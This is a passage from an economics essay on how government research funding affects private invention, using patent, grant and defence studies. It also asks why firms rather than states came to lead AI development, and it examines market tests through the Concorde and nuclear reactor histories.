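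New firms drew on federal research more than established ones. Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6% of patents held by companies with venture capital cited it, compared with 21.7% of all corporate patents. Patents that relied on federal research also seem to be more important. Corporate patents from 2010 that relied on it received an average of 6.33 citations from later patents over five years, while the others received 4.42. Fleming and colleagues still found a difference when they compared similar patents. Public research may have opened up more productive lines of work, or firms may cite more public science when they are already working on a promising subject.

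The 30% figure depends heavily on what counts as reliance. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses a narrower measure, the share of patents that came directly from government-funded research. That share reached nearly one in eight during the Second World War, more than five times the modern level, so the modern share must be below 2.5%. The government directly funds very few of the inventions that firms patent, but a great many of them draw on its research.

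A citation does not show that the cited research was necessary. Suppose one in ten scientific papers has federal support and inventors choose papers to cite at random. A patent that cites one paper has a 10% chance of counting as reliant on federally supported research, a patent that cites five has a 41% chance, and a patent that cites 14 has a 77% chance. Most patents in a field could therefore cite publicly funded science even if it made none of them possible. Fleming and colleagues found that growth in the number of citations per patent does not explain the upward trend in reliance, so this problem affects the estimated level of reliance more than the trend.

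Even when an inventor did learn something from a federally funded paper, another paper might have contained the same result, or the firm might have done the experiment itself a few years later. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that they have no counterfactual and so can't tell how much private research the federal money displaced. Their count also leaves out the benefits of research that influenced a patent through a chain of earlier patents, and of training the inventors.

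### Medical grants and private patents

The effect of public research is hard to measure because governments tend to fund promising fields, and firms invest in them too. Private patents might follow public grants even if the grants had no effect. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses the grant rules of the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, to get around this problem.

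Committees of scientists score each grant application to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each NIH institute, most of which specialise in a disease or a part of the body, then funds applications in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are about as good as those just below it, so a field whose borderline applications mostly land above the cutoff gets extra money largely by luck.

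A field with eight applications near the funding cutoff might expect four grants. If it gets six, at $1.5 million each, it has $3 million more than expected. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year, then counted the patents that drug and biotechnology companies took out on related subjects. An extra $10 million for a field led to about 2.7 more of these patents.

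That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents. Earlier versions gave different figures. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reported 3.1 patents, and another draft by Azoulay and colleagues (2015) reported 2.3. All three estimates are positive, and a simpler comparison that did not rely on windfalls gave 3.6.

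Azoulay and colleagues wanted to know whether public money merely replaced private effort, so they also counted private patents that cite no NIH research. The total rose, which would not have happened if public money had completely replaced private effort. This shows that public money increased private invention, but not that it increased private spending. Firms could have spent less on research and still patented more, for instance by hiring people trained with NIH grants.

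At least half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This is some of the best statistical support for Nelson's case for public funding, because a firm specialising in one disease would have missed much of the benefit if it had paid for the research itself.

Azoulay and colleagues put the stock-market value of the 2.7 patents at about $30 million, which they regard as an upper bound. But most patents never lead to a medicine. The researchers estimate that it took about $130 million in extra NIH funding to produce one more patent on a drug that had reached late-stage trials or approval.

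### Grants to small firms

The economist Sabrina Howell used a similar cutoff to study SBIR grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and the money runs out partway down the ranking. The data in her report for the department (Howell, 2019) cover applications between 1995 and 2013 to two programmes, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and one for fossil fuels.

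Howell (2014) estimated in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* that an early-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The National Academies cite her estimate that it also increased patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by at least 30%. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) found that the grants did more for firms that were short of money, and thought it unlikely that investors were simply treating a grant as a sign that a firm was good.

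The programme's second stage was much less effective. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of her research, reports that grants of about $1 million had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents. Nearly 40% of first-stage winners never applied for a second-stage grant, and many of those had already found venture capital. The rules discouraged them by barring firms from changing their business strategy or letting investors own more than half of the company.

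Howell's results may also explain why Wallsten found that SBIR grants displaced private investment. Grants to young firms new to the programme led to more private investment, while grants to larger firms that won repeatedly seemed to replace it, so a programme's average effect depends on which firms apply.

Howell and three colleagues found another difference, between two kinds of competition the US Air Force holds for small firms. In conventional competitions, the Air Force asks for something very specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In open competitions, which it added in 2018, firms could propose anything they thought it would need. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to patent, to attract venture capital and to see the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on any of these. This supports the view that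 officials often don't know what to ask for, but it doesn't support leaving the work to the market, since the Air Force paid for both kinds of competition.

Most of these comparisons measure how much better winners do than firms that narrowly lost, but some of the winners' gains may come at the losers' expense. If investors have only enough money for one of two similar firms, a grant may decide which one they choose without increasing total investment. In an agency-by-agency review of the programme, Cohen et al. (2026) report evidence of wider spillovers as well as direct results from the Department of Energy's awards, which makes it less likely that the gains are merely a transfer between firms.

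### Defence research and private spending

Governments spend heavily on defence research for reasons that have little to do with the prospects of civilian industry. For example, several increased this spending sharply after the attacks of September 2001. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) uses such changes to estimate how public research money affects the R&D that firms pay for themselves. Its data cover industries in many OECD countries and individual firms in France.

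The method uses each industry's usual share of its country's defence research budget to predict how much more money the industry should get when that budget grows. If aerospace usually gets a large share and food processing gets almost none, a military build-up should bring far more money to aerospace, even if aerospace has become no more promising. Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led firms to increase their own R&D by 5% to 6%, up from the working paper's estimate of 4.3%, as reported by ITIF (2019).

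The effect in dollars depends on how much government and business already spend. In an industry where their funding is equal, each additional public dollar would bring in 50 to 60 cents of private money. In the United States as a whole, where business funding is about four times federal funding, the same percentages would imply roughly $2 to $2.40. The estimate is an average over many countries and industries, so applying it to the whole United States is a large extrapolation.

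A military build-up also brings orders for equipment, and firms might do more research because they expect those orders, so part of the effect may come from procurement rather than research funding. Some of the extra spending may also go to higher salaries for the same engineers. Moretti and colleagues found that the additional private R&D raised productivity, which suggests that not all of the money went to higher salaries. They also found that firms in the same industry abroad increased their R&D, so some of the benefit went to countries that had not paid.

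### Wartime contracts and later technology clusters

Most studies of this kind deal with modest changes in funding, but Gross and Sampat looked at a huge one. Between 1940 and 1945 the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The contracts paid for work on radar, penicillin and early research on the atomic bomb, among much else. Before the war the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture.

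Gross and Sampat grouped American patents into clusters by county and technology, so electronics and chemicals in the same county are separate clusters. They compared clusters by the share of their 1940s patents that came from OSRD contracts. Before the war, the clusters that later got the most OSRD work had grown at the same rate as those that got none. By 1970, the clusters with the most OSRD work produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, inventors filed ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war.

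The growth came from many kinds of inventors, including new firms and firms that moved in from elsewhere. The original contractors and later federal research money don't account for it. Gross and Sampat think that OSRD brought researchers, manufacturers and military users together in a few places, which gave others a reason to go there. Eesley made a similar argument about Silicon Valley.

OSRD funded the strongest laboratories and technologies that looked important, and electronics would surely have grown after 1945 without it. The matching growth rates before the war are some reassurance, but these places may have been about to grow faster anyway. Some clusters may also have grown by drawing inventors away from others. But in the technologies that OSRD had funded most, American patenting rose more than foreign patenting after the war, which suggests that the country as a whole gained.

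Most OSRD money went to applied research, while Nelson and Arrow had made their strongest case for basic research. The result suggests that large applied programmes can also produce benefits over decades. Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying this result to the present, because research is now much larger and more international, and later attempts to create regional technology centres have often disappointed.

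### Productivity in the whole economy

Patents and research spending matter to most people only if they eventually lead to better or cheaper goods. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens tried to measure this effect directly. They went through the postwar research budgets of five large American agencies and picked out changes that Congress had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy at the time. They then tracked business productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, over the years after each change.

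One study found that more funding for non-defence research raised productivity, but only after most of a decade. Its first version estimated the return at 150% to 300%, and a later revision lowered this to between 140% and 210%. A return of 150% means that each additional dollar in the stock of government-funded research adds about $1.50 a year to business output. The study found no clear gain from defence research. This is hard to reconcile with Moretti and colleagues' result, although the two studies cover different countries and measure different things.

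These returns are very high, and they are estimated from a few large budget changes, such as the growth of the space programme in the 1960s. Many other things happened to the American economy in the ten years after each change, so the estimate is probably better evidence that the return is high than of its exact size.

### Evidence against large benefits

*The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries*, a 2003 OECD study, compared growth in rich countries from the 1970s to the 1990s. Countries where businesses did more R&D grew faster, but R&D in public institutes and universities brought no gain, and its estimated effect was even negative. Sceptics of public funding often cite this result because it suggests that public laboratories take scientists and money away from more productive work in firms.

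The study classified R&D by who carried it out, so work that firms did with government money counts as business research. A negative result for public laboratories therefore does not imply the same result for public funding. The OECD advised caution, since basic research may take a long time to affect growth and may do so by helping firms' own research. The comparison also covered few countries and had no equivalent of a funding cutoff. Fieldhouse and Mertens had better evidence on causes, though for only one country.

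Ashish Arora and colleagues raised a more troublesome objection in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023). They separated public science into published knowledge, people with doctorates, and inventions that universities patent. To find changes in funding unrelated to scientific promise, they used shifts in the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set agencies' budgets. They then compared established American companies whose fields depended on the affected agencies to different degrees.

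The companies hardly responded to published knowledge by itself. An increase in trained scientists led them to innovate more, but an increase in university inventions led them to do less research of their own, perhaps because start-ups were using those inventions to compete with them. If Arora and colleagues are right, large firms make little use of public research unless it comes through trained scientists or as a finished invention.

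This contradicts the patent studies less than it may seem to. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents by small companies as well as large ones, in an industry unusually close to academic science. Fleming and colleagues found that start-ups rely on federal research more than other firms do. According to the NBER summary, Howell and four colleagues found that when university researchers lost federal funding, their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by nearly half. Public science may do more to create competitors for large firms than to help those firms. This competition hurts incumbents but may be the main benefit of public science for customers.

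The same work on university researchers found that those who lost federal money became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but published less. Many had turned to private funders, who wanted to own the results. Judging the cuts by patents alone would therefore be misleading, because the rise in patenting would make the cuts look like a success.

### Why none of this shows who would have been first

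The studies that find benefits mostly estimate what a country would gain by spending somewhat more on research. Azoulay and colleagues, for example, compared fields that had slightly more NIH money with fields that had slightly less. Both groups had access to NIH, its earlier discoveries and the scientists it had trained, so a comparison of this kind can't show what medicine would look like if the government had never paid for research.

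Studies that rely on cutoffs also tell us only about borderline applications. The best proposals in a competition get money wherever the line falls, so the method can't show what difference funding makes to them. The study therefore leaves out a future breakthrough if its proposal ranks among the top few, or if it scores poorly because it looks too strange, as unusual ideas sometimes do.

Breakthroughs are also so rare that even a large effect of funding is hard to detect. Suppose a funded project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a breakthrough, and the same project without public money has half that chance. Public funding then doubles the rate of breakthroughs, which would be an enormous effect. But in a study with 1,000 projects in each group, there is about an 86% chance that neither group produces one. With a million projects in each group, the expected totals would be about 100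 breakthroughs and 50, but no funding agency has records of that size. Researchers count patents instead because patents are common enough to compare, but a simple count gives a patent on the transistor the same weight as one on an improved bottle cap.

Studies that compare grant winners with losing applicants can also count a delayed invention as one that was never made. A firm without a grant might make the same invention three years later, after the study has stopped collecting data. A different firm or another country might make it instead, and the comparison would not detect that. This matters little for most policy purposes, because getting a useful product three years earlier is still a benefit. It matters a great deal for learning whether states or firms would have made the invention first.

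Gross and Sampat come closest to studying a change on the scale of a breakthrough, but they compare American places with one another and with foreign countries that were fighting or recovering from the same war. They can therefore show that radar contracts changed where electronics grew, but not when a private firm would have developed the same radar. Like the R&D 100 Awards, counts of who builds the most notable AI models, now mainly firms, show who carried out the work but not whether anyone else would have done it.

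## Why did firms take the lead in AI?

Governments paid for much of the early research behind modern AI, but firms now build nearly all the leading systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) cites research showing that universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

### Public money and the first neural networks

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple, connected units. Training a network means showing it examples and adjusting the strength of each connection until its answers improve. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed an early neural network, the perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In a 1958 demonstration on an IBM computer, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after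 about 50 tries.

In the 1960s ARPA became the main American funder of AI, through laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. Most researchers there preferred programs that followed written rules. Funding for neural networks largely ended after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book about the perceptron's limits. Some military support returned later. The Office of Naval Research supported the work behind the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, still the standard way to train a network, and DARPA supported the Carnegie Mellon vehicles that a network learned to steer.

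Federal money supported early AI experiments such as the first AI program and the first chatbot. CSIS credits the National Science Foundation and NIH with these experiments, but the armed forces deserve more of the credit. The first AI program came partly from RAND, which worked for the Air Force, and the first chatbot, ELIZA, came from an MIT project that ARPA funded.

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want military funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that receives government money, supported him there. In 2004 it started a small programme under Hinton that brought together Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and others when few funders wanted to pay for research on neural networks. Private research had also contributed through Bell Labs, where LeCun had developed networks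 that could read the handwriting on bank cheques.

Neural networks also need examples to learn from. At Princeton and then Stanford, Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet, which grew to more than 14 million labelled pictures. Its categories came from WordNet, a Princeton database of English words that the Office of Naval Research had first funded. Workers on Amazon's online labour market did most of the labelling.

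### From a university result to commercial products

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the main object in a picture. Their network, later known as AlexNet, left the right answer out of its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Krizhevsky had trained the network in about a week on two graphics cards that Nvidia sold to video game players for around $500 each. Gamers, rather than any government or AI company, had paid for the chips' development.

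Firms reacted quickly. Google bought the three researchers' new company in March 2013, Facebook hired LeCun that December, and Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014. These firms already had uses for programs that could recognise speech, sort photographs or choose advertisements.

Eight researchers working at Google took the next major step in 2017, when they published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced a network design called the transformer. The leading earlier designs processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so developers can spread the work over many chips and train on far more text. Bengio's group in Montreal had developed attention, the basic technique for these comparisons, three years earlier.

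OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, used the published design for its GPT series of large language models. These models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. OpenAI had hardly changed the design. It had mostly made the network larger and trained it on more text, and GPT-3 could do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for.

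OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release, partly out of concern for its reputation. Google, like IBM with the relational database, was slower to sell its invention than a newcomer that had less to lose.

### How large is the firms' lead?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Firms alone produced 87 of them, firms and universities jointly produced five, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba accounted for 42. The research organisation Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results and frequent citation, so the list is not a complete count. A different selection might change the percentages somewhat, but would probably still show firms in the lead.

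Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers (large groups of specialised chips on one site) from 2019 to early 2025. The table combines their figures with Stanford HAI's.

| | Public or academic | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 1 | 87 |
| Share of AI supercomputing, 2019 | About 60% | Under 40% |
| Share of AI supercomputing, 2025 | About 15% | About 80% |
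| Hardware cost of the most expensive system, March 2025 | $600 million | $7 billion |
| US spending on AI, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | About $471 billion |

The last row shows that private investment in AI companies was 23 times as large as government contracts and grants over the same 12 years. The private figure includes money spent on marketing and other things besides research, so the gap in research spending is smaller. In 2025 alone, private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide, $285.9 billion of it in the United States, according to Stanford HAI.

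The supercomputer data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share may be higher. Ownership also differs from access, since a university or ministry can rent a company's machines.

Public computing grew over this period too. The US government's El Capitan has about 13 times the AI computing performance of Summit, the government machine that led the world in 2019. But Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 57 times Summit's performance. Colossus cost nearly 12 times as much as El Capitan and is about 4.5 times as powerful, so on these figures the government got more computing per dollar. The comparison is rough, because the cost of Colossus is an estimate and public buyers often get discounts. The government bought far fewer machines than firms did, and bought them for many kinds of science,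 but there is no sign that it fell behind by paying too much for them.

The US government's budgets for AI research are also small by comparison. In 2021 a national commission recommended raising non-defence spending on AI research to $16 billion by fiscal year 2025. CSIS puts the actual figure at roughly $3.3 billion, less than half the hardware cost of Colossus.

Firms' lead in AI makes it harder for governments to follow the technology's development. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, and Stanford HAI found that the most capable models were the least transparent. Firms also decide who may use their models, and in 2026 they limited some releases. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the size and performance of their computing systems.

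### Which explanations fit the timing?

Computing is now so expensive that universities cannot match the leading firms, but firms began to take the lead before costs rose that high. AlexNet needed about $1,000 worth of graphics cards. Google trained the largest version of the original transformer in three and a half days on eight chips, which a well-funded university laboratory could have managed. The cost of computing is therefore a better explanation of why universities have not caught up than of why they fell behind.

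It also does not explain why governments stayed out. If the US government spent the same share of the economy today as it did on the Manhattan Project at its peak, it would spend about $100 billion a year, enough to buy the hardware for 14 machines like Colossus.

OpenAI's history is evidence that cost mattered once the models grew. As a nonprofit, it received about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it set up a company that could pay returns to investors. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. OpenAI already had able researchers and a promising method, but it could not raise enough as a charity to scale the method up.

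The prospect of commercial value fits the timing better. Google and Facebook could use better image and speech recognition as soon as they had it, and they earned enough from advertising to pay for the research themselves. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle that began in the early 2020s, in which investment paid for larger machines, the machines produced more capable systems, and those systems attracted users and more investment.

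Commercial interest alone does not explain why firms took the lead. American companies had also invested in AI in the 1980s, and many of those that sold specialised AI computers failed. After 2012, however, the methods worked well on tasks that large companies already performed every day.

Pay probably also affected the timing. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Most US civil servants could earn no more than about $160,000 that year. A government laboratory run by a contractor could offer more, but would still have had trouble competing with Google. However, pay was high partly because of the work's commercial value, since firms that expected to profit from it bid up salaries.

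User data is a weaker explanation, at least for language models. Search queries and clicks gave Google an advantage in search and advertising. But OpenAI had few users when it trained GPT-3. Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages that a government or university could also have used.

Slow public budgeting helps to explain why governments did not respond. The US Department of Energy announced the contract for the El Capitan supercomputer in August 2019, and the machine entered full service more than five years later. xAI says it built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Part of this gap arose because xAI bought chips that were already on sale, while El Capitan's builders had to wait for new ones. Even so, a government that orders a machine five years ahead cannot easily respond to recent discoveries.

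China helps test the budgeting explanation because its government has been much more willing to fund AI companies. State-backed funds there invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, yet firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the country's leading models. Public money can evidently support an AI industry without moving the work into public laboratories.

AI's commercial value seems to be the most important of these explanations. It gave firms a reason to start early and to outbid universities for researchers. The growing cost of computing then made their lead hard to challenge, and governments were slow to try.

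### Did private capital really wait for the internet but not for AI?

Kim (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* that the state could shape the internet because it moved first, while private investors waited to see whether the technology would be profitable. In AI, by contrast, the commercial potential was visible early, and a few technology firms already had the data and software engineers, and eventually had the computing power too. They built the most important systems before governments had thought about how to govern them.

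Kim is right that firms led AI development over the last decade. The US government set many of the internet's technical rules while it was still paying for the network, but no government had a similar role in designing large language models. Private companies also had less reason to build the early internet than to develop AI. AT&T had a telephone business to protect and turned down packet switching, whereas better AI improved products that Google and Facebook already sold.

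But the comparison begins at different stages of the two technologies. Kim looks at the internet from its first message in 1969 and at AI from when firms began to advance large language models. The perceptron dates from 1958, more than 50 years before the surge in private investment that followed AlexNet, a longer delay than there was for computer networks.

Governments could have used those decades to agree on common standards or attach conditions to their grants, as they did with the internet. One reason they didn't is that neural network research mostly produced published papers, which anyone could use without the funder's permission. The early internet was a working network, so its users had to agree on how to run it.

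### What are states building now?

The most ambitious American project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national effort to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. According to Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), it brings together the department's 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 technical experts. The government has compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project.

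Groves hired firms to build plants for a weapon that only the government would own, whereas the Genesis Mission gives scientists access to models that firms developed for their own customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) names Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among the mission's partners.

The executive order required a demonstration of the Genesis Mission platform by the middle of 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The Energy Department showed a recorded demonstration in July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that users in the demonstration could choose a leading model through a common gateway and start work without waiting for a purchase to go through. They could also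 combine the models with the laboratories' data and simulations.

*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the programme had a first-year total of 297 projects by October. The department had set aside $293 million for the research teams. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) gives a much larger headline figure of $5 billion, which is still less than the hardware cost of Colossus. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the programme's director, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme.

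The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has the narrower aim of giving American researchers computing, data and tools. Congress asked for a plan at the start of 2021, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot three years later. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) found that companies donated most of the pilot's resources. Amazon's cloud business provided computing, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided access to models. Sitaraman and Parek think relying on firms is the quickest way for a government to offer AI services, but that it leaves the government dependent on them and may weaken its own understanding of the technology. The same trade-off applies to the Genesis Mission.

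European governments are putting more effort into building their own AI supercomputers. Stanford HAI counts 44 public or partly public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018. By late 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which offer computing power and technical help to start-ups and researchers. The continent's most powerful public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. The European Commission has also proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

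Switzerland has gone further than most countries by training a large language model in public institutions. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and code. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter per training token. For Apertus, that gives about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. Apertus was therefore well behind the frontier in scale, but outside researchers can study how it was made, which they cannot do with GPT-4.

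China is much closer to the frontier, but its firms do most of the model development. The government sets long-term goals, supports computing centres and invests through state funds. China had 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in 2025, more than any other region in Stanford HAI's count, though the count doesn't measure their size. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, as Quartz reported from the AI Index, and the gap had narrowed and widened several times in the previous year.

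Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American total. Stanford HAI warns that this comparison understates Chinese spending because it leaves out state funds. The Chinese state has a larger role in paying for AI development than the American state does, but firms lead in carrying out the work in both countries.

None of these projects gives a government its own frontier model. The Genesis Mission and NAIRR give researchers access to leading models, the European centres provide computing power, and Apertus is a smaller model that people can inspect. Some people want governments to take over the firms that have frontier models.

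### Does AI refute the case for state leadership?

The answer depends partly on which event counts as the breakthrough. AlexNet (2012) came from a public university, the transformer (2017) from Google, and the large language models of 2020 from OpenAI. Someone who dates modern AI from AlexNet will give public research more credit than someone who dates it from either of the later events.

Nelson and Arrow's theory fits this history fairly well. For about 50 years, neural networks were the kind of research they expected firms to neglect, because the benefits were distant and would be hard to keep from rivals. OpenAI's use of Google's transformer shows how hard it is for a firm to keep the benefits of its own research to itself. Once useful products were close, firms could expect to collect enough of the value to justify very large investments.

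The history gives less support to Mazzucato's claim that the state has to choose which technologies to pursue. ARPA did choose a direction for AI, and for many years it mostly favoured programs that followed written rules. Neural networks survived because a few researchers kept working on them and could seek money from more than one source. Hinton found support in another country, much as Forrester had found it in another branch of the armed forces. This is better evidence for funding many capable people than for choosing a mission.

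AI is also evidence that firms will sometimes pay for expensive, uncertain development even when no government has promised to buy the result. NASA and the Air Force bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, but no government played that role for large language models. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI a year before OpenAI had a commercial product.

The firms depended on earlier public investments in computers, chips and the internet, but so does almost any modern digital product. That dependence is therefore weak evidence that states led AI in particular.

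It is harder to say whether firms would have succeeded in AI without public research on neural networks. Bell Labs showed in the 1990s that a private laboratory could build a useful network and sell it to banks. But no firm scaled up the idea at the time, when computers were much slower and large collections of labelled pictures did not exist. If public researchers had not kept working on neural networks until 2012, firms would probably have taken them up later, once faster chips made the experiments cheap enough to try again.

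## What does selling an application reveal, and what does it hide?

The firms that lead in AI sell applications to customers who may refuse them, and they learn from what those customers buy and how they use it. A government laboratory with one guaranteed buyer lacks this market test. Mingardi complains that Mazzucato's account of innovation leaves out consumers and demand. But customers judge a product by what it does for them, and some of the worst harms of new technologies have fallen on other people or appeared decades later.

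### What customers can tell a developer

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 and expected offices to use it for dictation. He ranked music fourth in his list of uses. When a company began leasing phonographs to offices in the late 1880s, few wanted them, and those who tried them found them fragile and hard to use. In 1889 a businessman in San Francisco put coin-operated machines in a saloon, where customers paid a nickel to hear a recording. Within a few years, paying customers had shown how weak the office market was, which faults mattered, and what people would pay for and how much.

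A purchase is better evidence of value than a survey because the buyer gives something up. If 1,000 people each pay $100 for a product, it is worth at least $100,000 to them in total. If the product costs $150,000 to make, a firm will probably drop it. A government might have a reason to continue if the work has large spillovers, as SAGE did, but it needs other evidence that those benefits exist.

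Officials without customers often rely on a substitute measure. In Frey's example, Chinese officials pursued patent counts, which led to a flood of low-value filings.

### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together. In *Concorde*, Owen (2002) traced the decision through British cabinet papers. Ministers expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. Julian Amery, the aviation minister, reported that the manufacturers could sell at least 150 aircraft, although another cabinet paper that month had put likely sales at "substantially less than 170."

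Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline BOAC would put their own money into the project. Their refusal was a cheap and accurate test of the market for it. The government responded by underwriting BOAC's commitment, which removed the airline's reason to be cautious.

By 1967, 16 airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes. These options only reserved places in the delivery queue, and George Edwards, the head of the British manufacturer, called them "phoney orders." Airlines feared falling behind competitors, and many had also reserved places for a planned American supersonic airliner. In January 1973 Pan American gave up its options, and the market outside Britain and France collapsed.

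Hansard (1980), the official record of the British Parliament, puts the manufacturers' total development costs at £1,134 million, nearly seven times the highest estimate of 1962, partly because of inflation. By the end of 1979, sales and leases had covered only 40% of the British manufacturers' production costs and 46% of the French manufacturers', and none of the development costs. Hansard (1979) puts Britain's net spending by the end of 1978 at £1.96 billion in 1979 prices.

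The manufacturers built 16 Concordes for airline service, and San José State University counts nine as sold. The governments later gave the two national airlines the remaining marketable aircraft and let them write off the cost of the earlier ones, so Owen describes all 14 as effectively free. The airlines then made an operating profit at premium fares, but too few passengers would pay enough to cover the cost of building the aircraft.

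Ministers received bad news about the market for Concorde many times but could do little in response. In 1964 a new British government wanted to cancel the project but feared that France would take legal action under the 1962 treaty. A parliamentary committee later criticised the two governments for approving the whole project in one stage, without points at which either could withdraw. By early 1974 British and French officials agreed that the market had virtually disappeared, but the governments still chose to finish the 16 aircraft.

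The economist David Henderson, who had worked at the aviation ministry, blamed part of the problem on state engineers who monopolised the advice ministers received. According to *When Missions Fail* (2023), he estimated that Concorde and a British nuclear reactor programme together lost about £33 billion in 2023 prices.

### How early orders can bias the test

The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core and slow down neutrons. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea with one in 1955. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that the Navy's early development work largely explains why light-water reactors came to dominate electricity generation, although experts considered other designs better.

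Cowan's explanation relies on increasing returns, where a technology improves as more people use it. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 10% each time the number built to the same design doubles. The first reactor of design A costs $100 million, and the first of design B costs $90 million. If the Navy pays for eight of A, the eighth costs about $73 million. A power company comparing prices will then choose A, although the eighth B would have cost about $66 million. Each new order for A widens its price advantage, and nobody finds out how good B could have been.

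Subsidies and discounts made the comparison even less informative. The government paid for most of the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 and used Rickover's type of reactor. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete light-water station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold about a dozen stations this way and lost heavily on them. Power companies ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, before Oyster Creek had produced any electricity. They were responding to prices that the manufacturers had set to win the market, so they learned little about what a reactor would cost.

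Military orders also helped make integrated circuits cheaper, but reactors took years to build and cost far too much for manufacturers to try many designs. Light water was not the obvious choice, according to both Cowan and Nuclear Engineering International. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate.

It is less clear that light water was the wrong choice. The British reactor in Henderson's estimate was gas-cooled, and France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Cowan's account is more convincing as an explanation of why nobody compared the designs fairly early on than as proof that another design would have done better.

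### Why public programmes continue after bad news

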